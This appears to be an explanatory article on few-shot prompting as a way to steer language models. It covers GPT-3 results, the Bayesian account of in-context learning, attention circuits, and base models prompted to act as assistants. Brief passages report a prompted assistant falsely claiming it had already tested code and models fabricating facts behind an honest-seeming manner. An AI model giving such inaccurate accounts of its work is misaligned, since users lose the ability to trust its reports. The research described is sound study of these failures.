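# Few-shot prompting as a way to steer language models, and the behaviours that examples fail to convey

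## What few-shot prompting is

Few-shot prompting is a way of steering a language model by example. A user writes a few sample inputs, each with the output it should get, and places them before the real input for the model to continue the pattern. The model itself does not change. The method became widely known in 2020, when researchers at OpenAI showed that their model GPT-3 could translate sentences or answer trivia questions when given a few examples of each task. Since then, people have also used examples to set how a model behaves, such as how long its replies are, what tone they take, and whether it admits to not knowing something. This second use raises the questions of how well examples steer a model and which behaviours they fail to convey.

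### Tokens, prediction and two kinds of model

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, estimates that 1,000 tokens are about 750 words. Given the tokens t₁ to tᵢ, the model computes P(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ), the conditional distribution over the next token. To produce a sentence, a program picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats.

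To train a model, developers feed it passages from a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to reduce the error in its predictions. The weights then stay fixed. Without further training, a user can change the model's behaviour only through the text it is given or by intervening in the computation itself. The examples, input and reply must all fit within a maximum length, called the context window. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Systems of the mid-2020s have windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a few reach millions.

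A model with only this training is a base model. It produces likely text, which often doesn't help the person who typed the prompt. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes part of GPT-3's bad behaviour to the company having trained it to predict internet text, while customers wanted it to carry out tasks. In OpenAI's example, the prompt asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind: to explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, then the big bang. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. On a webpage, a line like that could well belong to a list of exercises.

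An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into such a model, InstructGPT. The team first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with good replies written by contractors. Contractors then ranked the model's alternative replies to prompts. The team trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores as the reward in a last round of training.

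Many later assistants were trained in broadly similar ways. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that the tuning data has a special marker before each reply, and that the reply always does what the request asked. The marker becomes a cue that a successful answer comes next. A base model has no such cue, so a few-shot prompt has to supply one.

### A prompt in full

Here is a complete few-shot prompt with three examples:

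```
Question: What is the capital of Peru?
Answer: Lima.

Question: Who wrote Middlemarch?
Answer: George Eliot.

Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
Answer: Mercury.

Question: Which river runs through Cairo?
Answer:
```

A capable base model will very probably continue with "The Nile." It will then tend to write a fifth question, because the text looks like a quiz, so the program that runs the model usually cuts the output off at the line break.

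Without the three pairs, the question about Cairo has many more plausible continuations. The correct answer is one, but so are a list of four options, as in a school test, a second question, or the opening of a travel article. Keeping the words "Question" and "Answer" narrows the range less than one might expect. Chan and colleagues observe that textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake, and that a base model can reproduce this pattern by answering wrongly. They found passages of deliberately incorrect reasoning in a corpus that developers use for training. An instruction-tuned model would answer the bare question, perhaps in a full sentence with a remark about the delta, so for that model the three pairs only set the form of the answer.

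Millière puts the general case in symbols. A task is a mapping f from inputs x to outputs y. The prompt contains K pairs followed by a new input,

(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (x_K, y_K), x

and the model has to produce ŷ = f̂(x), where f̂ is whatever approximation of f it can extract from the pairs. Each pair is an example, or "shot", so the prompt above is 3-shot, and a prompt with no pairs is zero-shot.

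Researchers call the resulting change of behaviour in-context learning, though the term can cover more than learning from examples. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, apply it to any use of earlier text to improve later predictions, including working out what a pronoun refers to. They see few-shot prompting as a narrow case, in which the useful structure is a relation that repeats from pair to pair. "Learning" may not be the right word, since on one influential account the model uses the examples to infer which task or kind of text it is in the middle of.

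### What GPT-3 showed

Before 2020, the usual way to get good results on a language task was fine-tuning, which means changing a model's weights by training it further on chosen data. Each task needed its own set of thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well a model could perform without fine-tuning. An earlier model tested without it had scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

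They trained eight models, from 125 million weights up to the 175 billion of GPT-3, and ran them in three settings with the weights frozen throughout. In the zero-shot setting the model got only an instruction in plain language. The one-shot setting added a single example. In the few-shot setting the prompt held as many examples as the context window allowed, typically 10 to 100, which the team drew at random from the task's training set. For the largest model, Brown and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers:

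| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

GPT-3's TriviaQA score beat those of fine-tuned systems that also had to answer from memory. The examples raised its score much more on WebQuestions, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions in that test, or the style of its answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training data. If so, much of the examples' benefit there came from showing what sort of answer the test accepts.

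The LAMBADA test, for example, asks for the final word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that it ends there, so a base model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Several examples, each with a blank filled by a single word, make it clear that the answer is one final word, but giving only one example made performance worse than giving none.

The main result is that few-shot scores, averaged over 42 tests, rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. On WebQuestions, examples raised the smallest model's score from 1.8% to 5.5% and the largest model's from 14.4% to 41.5%. The largest model gained 27 points and the smallest under 4, but both scores roughly tripled, so on this test the largest model benefited more only if gains are measured in points. LAMBADA gives firmer evidence that large models benefit more from examples, because the fill-in-the-blank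 examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised the largest model's by 10%.

Even with examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, or whether two sentences use a word in the same sense. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training. They thought the answer might vary by task.

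### From tasks to conduct

All of these tests have right answers. Within two years, researchers were using examples for a less definite goal, which was to make a model behave well in general. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they got a fair way towards one by prompting a base model with fourteen invented conversations. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used three fixed examples and a set of standing instructions for a similar purpose.

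Askell and colleagues also doubted that prompting would be enough. They thought a prompt may only get a model to imitate some blend of what its training text already contains. They were especially worried about honesty, because they wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, and a prompted model might instead imitate an honest person and offer to book a flight, which the model cannot do.

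Ouyang and colleagues made an early measurement of the gap that remains after few-shot prompting. They asked contractors to choose between replies to requests from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions 71% of the time. An even match would be 50%, so the examples closed a sizeable part of the gap, but less than half. This result is for one prompt and one model of 2022, and a better prompt might have done better.

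### Four ways of steering a model

Showing examples is one of four common ways to steer a model, and they differ in what they alter.

Few-shot examples and instructions both steer a model by changing the text in its context window, and their effect ends when that text leaves the window. An instruction such as "Answer in one line" describes the behaviour that an example would show. Instructions work best on models trained to follow them, but Lampinen and colleagues note that even base models respond to them somewhat. A base model may respond better still to a description of who is speaking. In one experiment they recount, a line introducing a "masterful French translator" got better translations from a model than simple few-shot prompts did.

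Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the change persists across prompts. Askell and colleagues add that fine-tuning shifts the model's predictions about text in general, while a prompt leaves those predictions in place and adds a condition to them. They found that prompting can work better than fine-tuning when there is very little data.

The last way alters activations, the numbers a model computes between reading the text and predicting a token. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) calculated the difference between the average activations for a behaviour and for its opposite, then added a scaled copy of that difference at one layer of the model while it was writing. This method doesn't change the text or the weights.

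So far, prompting has mostly steered models better than changing their activations has. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to bring out traits of personality, sentiment and style in three instruction-tuned models. They graded replies from 0 to 4 on a combination of how well they showed the trait, how well they followed the request and how fluent they were. On one of the models, Google's Gemma-2-9B, replies scored 0.81 without steering, 3.10 with a prompt that had no examples, 3.12 with a prompt that had three examples, and 2.56 with the best activation method. The gap grew when the target was very specific, such as using one particular word. The best activation method then fell to 1.72, while prompts stayed at around 3.

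The ranking may not last. A prompt also works by changing activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern that popular activation methods fail to reproduce. When they trained small models to imitate this pattern, the results compared well with prompting on two sets of tests.

### Base models and deployed assistants

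Most models people now use are instruction-tuned. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its paying developers in January 2022, and today's chat assistants have all had similar training. Much of the classic evidence on few-shot prompting, including everything in the table above, comes from base models. Chan and colleagues argue that findings about reasoning in one kind of model may not hold for the other, because the two are trained for different purposes.

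The warning applies at least as much to steering. With a base model, the examples have to establish that an answer should come next and what kind of speaker is giving it. An assistant already has habits from training, which the examples may reinforce or conflict with. If a base model fails to refuse a dangerous request after three examples of refusal, we learn little about an assistant that refuses such requests anyway.

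The distinction between the two kinds has also become less clear. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between the bulk of pretraining and the final tuning, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models are given instruction data at this stage. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such mixture, which combines ordinary text with requests and replies covering dialogue, reasoning, mathematics and code. Ordinary web text may also contain the output of other assistants. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats the training data of OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such output, but cannot rule it out for newer base models like Llama and Mistral. A recent base model that answers a question politely and to the point without examples in the prompt may therefore have been trained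 on many such answers.

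## How examples change what a model predicts

Few-shot prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so its effect must come from how the model processes the examples. According to the leading account, the model infers from the examples what kind of text the prompt is, then predicts what usually comes next in text of that kind. This account broadly fits few-shot behaviour, but several of its exact predictions are wrong.

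### Reading a list and training on it

A base model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 gives 64 a very high probability of coming next. Askell and colleagues compared this with models fine-tuned on the same list. With enough training, the fine-tuned models gave the next number a very high probability once a count was under way, but they never gave 64 a high probability at the start of a text.

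Let P(X) be the probability that a model gives to a text X with nothing before it, and P(X | C) the probability that it gives to X straight after a prompt C. If C is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, the most likely X is 64, 65, 66 and so on. Fine-tuning on the list instead raises P(X) for texts like the list itself, which start with 1 rather than 64.

Askell and colleagues also found a way to train a model to approximate P(X | C) without the prompt. They called this context distillation, and its main use is to avoid processing a long prompt each time.

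A model continues a count because ordinary text is full of counts. The reason three question-and-answer pairs work so well on GPT-3 is less obvious, because OpenAI never trained it to learn from examples in a prompt.

### Inferring the kind of text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, attributed in-context learning to the coherence of documents. A short biography on Wikipedia, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the later sentences better if it can infer from the earlier ones that the page is a biography. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that shapes a whole document its latent concept. For a few-shot prompt, the latent concept is the task, style or author that best explains the text.

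In one example, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". On the inference account, the two complete lines make it likely that the text pairs names with nationalities, as biographies do, and such a text would continue with a nationality.

Write x for the whole prompt, y for a possible continuation and c for a concept. The prediction is then an average over concepts:

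p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | x, c) · p(c | x)

Each concept contributes the continuation that it would lead to, weighted by its probability given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies the weight:

p(c | x) ∝ p(c) · p(x | c)

Here p(c) is the prior, which reflects how common the concept was in the training text. The likelihood, p(x | c), is the probability of this prompt if c were the right concept. If concepts did generate the training text, any model that predicted that text perfectly would give the same probabilities as these formulas, even if it didn't contain them anywhere.

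Suppose 1 in 100 of the texts a model might be reading comes from a target source, which answers 90% of questions in one line. The other 99 come from sources that answer 30% of questions in one line. The prompt shows several questions with one-line answers. Based on length alone, each example is three times as likely if the text comes from the target source as if it comes from another, so each one triples the odds that the text comes from the target.

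| Examples | Odds for the target | Probability of the target | Probability that the next reply is one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 31% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% | 35% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% | 57% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% | 73% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 99 | 98.5% | 89% |

After four examples, for instance, the probability of the target is 81 / (81 + 99), or 45%. The probability that the next reply is one line long is then 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.3, or 57%. Most of the increase in the target's probability comes between the third example and the sixth, when it rises from 21% to 88%.

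The same arithmetic gives some cases in which examples would fail. A concept with a prior of zero stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains. Examples that are equally likely under two concepts don't change the odds between them, which is the problem with examples that fit several rules. One-line replies also can't become more frequent than 90% in this case, because the target source writes them only that often.

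The joins between examples in a few-shot prompt can mislead a model because they create sequences that are rare in ordinary text. In a biography, for instance, "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely comes straight after "German". Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still infer the right concept. For each rival concept, they compared how differently it and the right concept predict the tokens inside an example with how much error the joins can introduce. If the difference is larger than the error for every rival, the rivals' weight shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, and the model's top answer becomes the best one available. Longer examples help because they contain more tokens that distinguish the concepts, in the inputs as well as the outputs.

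The proof assumes that a simple random process generates each document, that the model has learned its training distribution exactly, and that the training text includes the target concept. To see what happens with real training, Xie and colleagues built an artificial corpus of about 10 million tokens from five concepts and trained small transformers (the design behind most current language models) on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. On one version of the corpus, accuracy also rose from 60% with 4 layers to 85% with 16.

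The examples didn't help when the prompts came from concepts missing from the training corpus. Nor did they help a model trained on a corpus with only one concept, where predicting the text never required inferring the concept. In some settings, a few examples lowered accuracy and further examples restored it, much as a single example hurt GPT-3 on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar layout interferes with prediction at first.

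The failure on concepts absent from training would matter a great deal for steering if it held for large models, but five artificial concepts poorly represent the text on the internet. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by combining familiar content with familiar operations such as copying or reordering.

### The shape of the learning curve

In the worked case, the eighth example counts for as much as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allowed for later examples to count for less, and fitted the resulting formula to real models. They use the logarithm of the odds, which turns repeated multiplication into addition. After N examples of the target behaviour,

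log odds = b + γ · N^(1−α)

The constant b is the log of the prior odds, γ measures how much evidence an example carries, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value. When α is 0, the formula is plain Bayesian updating on independent examples. Bigelow and colleagues added α because earlier work had found that predictions improve as a power of the amount of context, more slowly than plain Bayesian updating would predict.

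To get a probability p from log odds L, one computes p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). Plotted against N^(1−α), this is an S-shaped curve. The probability barely moves at first, then climbs quickly, then levels off. The halfway point, where the target becomes as likely as its alternative, comes at

N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the worked case, b is −4.6 and γ is 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. Without a discount, N* is about 4.18. With α at 0.5, it is the square of that, or about 17. The other example counts are squared too, so the target now needs 25 examples to reach 71% and 64 to reach 98.5%. The discount adds the most examples for rare behaviours. If the prior odds were 1 to 9,999, the halfway point would be about 8 examples without the discount and 70 with it.

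These values of α and γ are only for illustration, but they show why a failed few-shot prompt can be hard to interpret. With prior odds of 1 to 99 and α at 0.5, three examples would raise the target's probability from 1% to 6%. Someone who tried three examples and saw no change couldn't tell whether examples can't convey the behaviour or three were too few.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, and repeated the tests on similar models from Alibaba and Google. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. Each set represents a persona that an assistant normally gives little probability to: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, or someone who believes that life has no meaning. A prompt held up to 128 questions, each followed by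 the persona's yes or no answer. They then measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new question.

They also steered the model's activations towards or away from each persona. In the formula, this adds a·m to the log odds, where m is the strength of the steering and a is a constant. Activation steering therefore works like a change in the prior, whereas examples work as evidence. In the worked case with α at 0.5, steering that raised the prior odds tenfold would lower the halfway point from 17 examples to about 4.

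The formula has only four adjustable numbers, but it closely predicted the measured probabilities at steering strengths that the team had left out when fitting it. The correlation was r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The predicted halfway points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97.

This result is weaker evidence for the theory behind the formula. The held-out data involved the same personas as the fitted data, so nobody could have used the result to predict how many examples a new behaviour would need. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many prompts, and the model's response to a single prompt may be less orderly. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a closely related curve and proposes that b depends on how complex the hypothesis is, and that a more complicated rule needs more examples to overcome its low prior. If complexity could be measured independently,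 the formula would be easier to test on new behaviours.

### Recognising a task and learning one

In the cases so far, the examples have only selected among things the model already knows. Brown and colleagues left open whether examples did more than that for GPT-3. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that if the training text is a mixture of tasks, a model can pick up one of them from a limited number of examples, and that in this setting it does so more by identifying the task than by learning it.

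In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues reported that replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely lowered accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Suppose a model sorts a film review correctly even though the example reviews in its prompt were marked "positive" or "negative" at random. It can't have learned how to sort from those labels, so presumably the reviews and the two words were enough to indicate a familiar task.

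Labels do matter in other settings, however. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave base models up to a dozen sentences with invented labels. A complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter was labelled "bar", and a pleasant evening with friends was labelled "foo". When the next sentence was about a place that the speaker wouldn't go back to, the model predicted "bar". It could not have learned that link from its training text, so it must have learned it from the prompt.

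Models can even learn labels that contradict the usual meaning of the words. Gao and Gao cite a 2023 finding by Wei and colleagues that large models follow reversed labels in the examples, while small ones don't. Bigelow and colleagues swapped the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative" in a test with financial news, and found much the same learning curve as for the personas.

These results are consistent with each other if learning a distinction is separate from learning the names for it. The models could already tell a good evening from a bad one. They could learn from the examples which word to use for each, even when the words normally meant something else. This is more than recognising a task, but much less than acquiring a distinction the model never had. A behaviour such as admitting ignorance may depend on a distinction of that harder kind, between what the model knows and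 what it doesn't.

The inputs in examples also carry information that the prompt writer may not have intended. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) examines correctly labelled examples in prompts for sentiment analysis, logic and mathematical word problems. Such examples can still lower accuracy if their inputs differ in kind from the real input. The paper proposes that the model infers the task, the kind of input and the decision rule from the whole set of examples. This explanation agrees with the proof by Xie and colleagues, in which every token of an example counts as evidence. It also implies that examples convey whatever they have in common, whether or not the writer meant to show it.

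### What happens inside the model

Researchers have found some of the mechanisms by which examples change a model's predictions. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Small components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Gao and Gao summarise two earlier findings about what particular heads do.

Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If a text contains "foo bar" and later "foo" again, the head raises the probability of "bar". This kind of copying could maintain a prompt's layout, since the same words recur in every example, but it can't answer a question that hasn't appeared before.

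The other finding is closer to a latent concept. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues showed that a few attention heads carry a compact description of the task from the examples to the position where the answer begins. Hendel's group called these descriptions task vectors, and Todd's group called them function vectors.

Gao and Gao worked out how attention heads combine when a model learns invented labels. They studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights. As the model reads each example, about twenty heads in its middle layers copy information from the sentence to the label's position, such as whether the sentence was pleasant or unpleasant. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the new sentence with this stored information and copy the labels that match.

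Two other mechanisms regulate the lookup. The first detects whether any label has appeared more than once. If none has, the matching heads attend to the start of the prompt, and no label gains an advantage. The second is a group of about two dozen heads that suppress the most recent label. When Gao and Gao disabled these heads, the model's preference for the right label nearly tripled, but the model also became biased towards the most recent one.

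To find out what each part does, the researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed in one place and copied activations from one run into the other. In one test, they kept every label but replaced one of the six sentences with a sentence of the opposite kind. This cut the odds in favour of the original answer by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same kind changed the odds by less than a tenth. So the sentence's kind was what mattered for the final answer.

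This description is incomplete, because the matching heads accounted for only about 60% of the effect of switching a sentence from one kind to the other. But Gao and Gao found the same parts in models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and the base model's heads still did this work after instruction tuning. This suggests that tuning builds on the existing mechanism rather than replacing it.

Each matching head divides a roughly fixed total amount of attention among the matching examples, however many there are. This could be one reason why later examples add less than earlier ones.

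All of this concerns sorting sentences into a few classes. Gao and Gao don't cover instructions or long replies, so the circuit doesn't yet explain how fourteen conversations set an assistant's tone. A tone has no single label to look up, so a task vector may be a better guess at how a model stores tone.

### Testing the inference account

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) proves the Bayesian account for an idealised learner, a model trained only on few-shot prompts. To make each prompt, one picks a type of task at random, then a function of that type, then pairs of inputs and noisy outputs. The predictor with the lowest average squared error is the Bayesian one, which averages over all the functions, weighting each by how well it fits the examples.

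Wakayama and Suzuki split a trained model's error into its distance from that ideal predictor and the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has. They show that the distance shrinks as the model trains on more and longer prompts. The remaining uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, as in the worked case, where each example cut the odds against the target by a factor of three. They conclude that tests with few examples mainly measure whether a model can identify the task, while those with more measure how well it learns within that task.

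The theorem's limit on the distance from the Bayesian predictor applies to a simplified transformer that attends equally to every example. In experiments, an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer also stayed close to the Bayesian predictor on artificial problems with numerical inputs and outputs. The language models that people prompt, however, learned from web text, in which neat lists of examples are only one form among many. The theorem therefore shows that training can produce a model close to the Bayesian predictor, but not that it did so for these models.

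The discount that Bigelow and colleagues needed suggests that the model is not quite a strict Bayesian, which would give each independent example full weight. The Bayesian account could still hold if the model treats the examples as partly repeating one another. *Belief or Circuitry?* interprets the discount, α, this way.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran a stricter check. Suppose a model has read the results for 50 patients in a drug trial and gives the next patient a 60% chance of recovery. If it then invents results for the next 49 patients and predicts the one after that, its average prediction over many repetitions should still be 60%, because the invented results add no new information. Every Bayesian learner has this property when the order of the data doesn't matter.

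Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The property held over short invented sequences, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink as it should with more data. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, which seems right for those models if the Bayesian claim is meant exactly. The results count less against the Bayesian account as a rough guide to few-shot prompting, where a person supplies the examples and the model usually has to produce only one reply.

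Newer models have trouble with a different requirement, that the same evidence should count equally in any form. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either one by one or as total heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and used the shift in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence counted as. A Bayesian would count it as 64 in both forms. Depending on the model, it counted as 20 to 53 tosses when the prompt listed them individually and 9 to 151 when it gave the totals. The models ranged from 8 to 397 billion weights, and the largest were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

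Li and colleagues also found that examples can change what a model does without much changing what it reports. In Llama-3.1-8B, a list of 64 tosses strongly affected the probability of heads as the next item, but stating the coin's bias had almost no effect. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the smaller models gave estimates that followed the stated bias and depended little on the list. In the larger models, the list also affected the estimate. Asking a small model to describe the pattern in the examples is therefore a poor test of whether the examples have worked.

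Size does help on some measures. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave evidence to seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, over several turns of a conversation. The larger models accumulated the evidence better, and their updates occasionally matched the Bayesian answer. This is compatible with the result from Li and colleagues, who tested whether a model gives the same evidence the same weight when it is presented in different forms.

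Letting a model write out its reasoning makes a bigger difference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify fictional proteins from a series of experiments, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Without written reasoning, the models' stated probabilities moved far from the correct ones within a few experiments. Recent models came close to the exact answer when they wrote out their reasoning, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as a perfect Bayesian at picking experiments and finding the protein. Similarly, in the study by Li and colleagues, the 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form once the model had written down the totals in a reasoning step.

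Filbry and colleagues tested a model's stated beliefs. A model that writes out a calculation using Bayes' rule is doing something different from a base model that predicts the next token after three examples. Their result shows that a model can calculate correctly when it has room to write out the steps, but it doesn't show that the quick inference a model makes in few-shot prompting, without writing out the steps, is any less approximate.

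De Wynter (2025) raises a more general challenge in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*. De Wynter accepts that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but asks how good a form of learning it is. A large set of experiments varied the prompts' style and wording and the distribution of the data, while accounting for possible memorisation. According to TechTalks (2025), some prompts replaced meaningful words with nonsense but left the examples unchanged. Accuracy kept improving with more examples and often peaked at 50 to 100.

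When the prompt contained many examples, it made little difference which model de Wynter used, how the prompt was worded or how the examples were chosen. De Wynter concludes that the models were picking up regularities in the prompt rather than learning robustly. Their accuracy was sensitive to the distribution of the data, especially when the examples included step-by-step reasoning. It also varied between formally similar tasks, which a model that had learned the underlying rule should have found about equally hard. De Wynter considers in-context learning effective but limited in how far it generalises to new tasks.

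The inference account is consistent with much of this criticism. When a surface pattern fits the examples as well as the rule a person had in mind, Bayes' rule gives more weight to whichever has the higher prior, and the model's prior comes from its training text. If surface patterns were usually enough to predict that text, the model will also tend to infer them from a handful of examples.

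## Making a pretrained model an assistant with examples alone

If examples change what kind of text a base model predicts, then a transcript of a good assistant should make the model continue as a good assistant. Researchers have tested this since 2021 and found that, with a handful of examples, a base model answers single questions surprisingly well, in some cases as well as a tuned model, but that tuned models usually do better in longer conversations. Most of the prompts also included a short description of the assistant, so the results rarely came from examples alone.

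### Fourteen invented conversations

In 2021, Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote fourteen conversations between a person and an AI assistant, totalling about 4,600 words. Askell and colleagues placed these conversations before the input to base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. A short introduction describes the assistant as helpful, polite and honest, and it behaves that way in every conversation. None of the conversations shows it refusing a dangerous request or resisting an attempt to manipulate it.

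To measure the effect, the team wrote about 200 test items, roughly fifty each on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and fifty on other matters. Each item consists of a request q with a better and a worse reply, and the model passes if it favours the better one. For each reply a, the team computed

log [ P(a | q) / P(a) ]

which measures how much the request raises the reply's probability. Using P(a | q) alone would penalise long replies, because each further token lowers the probability of the whole.

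With the fourteen conversations in the prompt, the models chose the better reply more often, and their accuracy rose faster with model size. They improved even on harmlessness, which none of the conversations demonstrated. The inference account can explain this, since a speaker as courteous and careful as the one in the examples probably also avoids doing harm. But the models only had to pick the safer of two replies, which is easier than declining a request.

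The models scored best on honesty, which the team found ironic because the same models made things up when people talked to them. On the honesty items, a model earned credit for preferring accurate or humble replies, regardless of what the model being tested knew. It could therefore pass by recognising how an honest expert sounds, which is the "honest-seeming facade" the team had worried about.

Two other tests changed more than the examples. In one, the models completed sentences, half of which had toxic openings. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt. Adding it reduced toxicity, and on the toxic openings the reduction was greatest in the largest models. But the request to the prompted models was also reworded to ask for a non-toxic ending, and their reply began by saying the ending would be harmless. Some of the improvement may come from that wording.

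In the other test, versions of the models with extra training on code wrote Python functions. The prompt made the small models worse at this and the two largest better. The team thinks the prompt confused the small ones. Here too the request was framed as a conversation, in which the assistant says it has already tested the function. This was false, even though the prompt was meant to make the models honest.

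Contractors also compared models in about 6,000 head-to-head trials. A prompt with one conversation beat the full prompt of fourteen 44% of the time in the 13-billion-weight model and 47% of the time in the largest, so the other thirteen conversations helped only slightly. Nobody measured how much the first one helped, because a model with no prompt would probably not have kept to the dialogue format or stopped at the end of its turn.

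### A prompt against training

In the InstructGPT study (Ouyang et al., 2022), contractors preferred the tuned model to few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time, but the few-shot prompt had taken little effort to write. Two members of the team each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for their two best prompts, and the team kept the one whose replies scored highest with its reward model.

This prompt clearly improved on plain GPT-3. Fine-tuning on replies written by contractors raised the ratings further, and training on the contractors' rankings raised them again. Contractors even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to few-shot GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many.

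Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks. Contractors rated the results no higher than those from GPT-3 prompted with a few suitable examples, which had taken an hour to find. The researchers attribute this to the choice of tasks. Public collections contain a lot of classification and short-answer tasks, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Most customers wanted open-ended writing or brainstorming.

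### Examples chosen for each request

By 2023, better base models were freely available, and researchers could try the same thing on them. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) used Meta's Llama-2 and chose new examples for every request. A search program picked the most closely related examples, about nine on average, from a set of 9,716 requests paired with replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and put them in the prompt.

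Han had GPT-4 compare the replies with those of an older OpenAI assistant, text-davinci-003. Without examples, the 13-billion-parameter base model won 11.4% of the time. With retrieved examples it won 78.4%, not far behind the 84.1% of Meta's chat version. With examples picked at random from the same collection it won 62.9%, so about three quarters of the gain did not require examples relevant to the request. The model presumably learned from them that it should answer, and what sort of answer to give.

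When Han asked for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast, the model sometimes declined and sometimes wrote one. The retrieved examples also included both refusals and ordinary replies.

### Is assistant training mostly style?

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, also from 2023, first examines what assistant training changes in a model's output. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had the chat version of Llama-2-7b answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely next token. For each token in a reply, they gave the base model the request and the part of the reply before that token, then checked where the token stood in the base model's ranking of possible next tokens.

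On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words used in refusals and warnings, such as "cannot". Words that carried information rarely changed. In one reply, the answer "Chihuahua" and the facts about the dog's size were mostly the base model's top-ranked tokens too.

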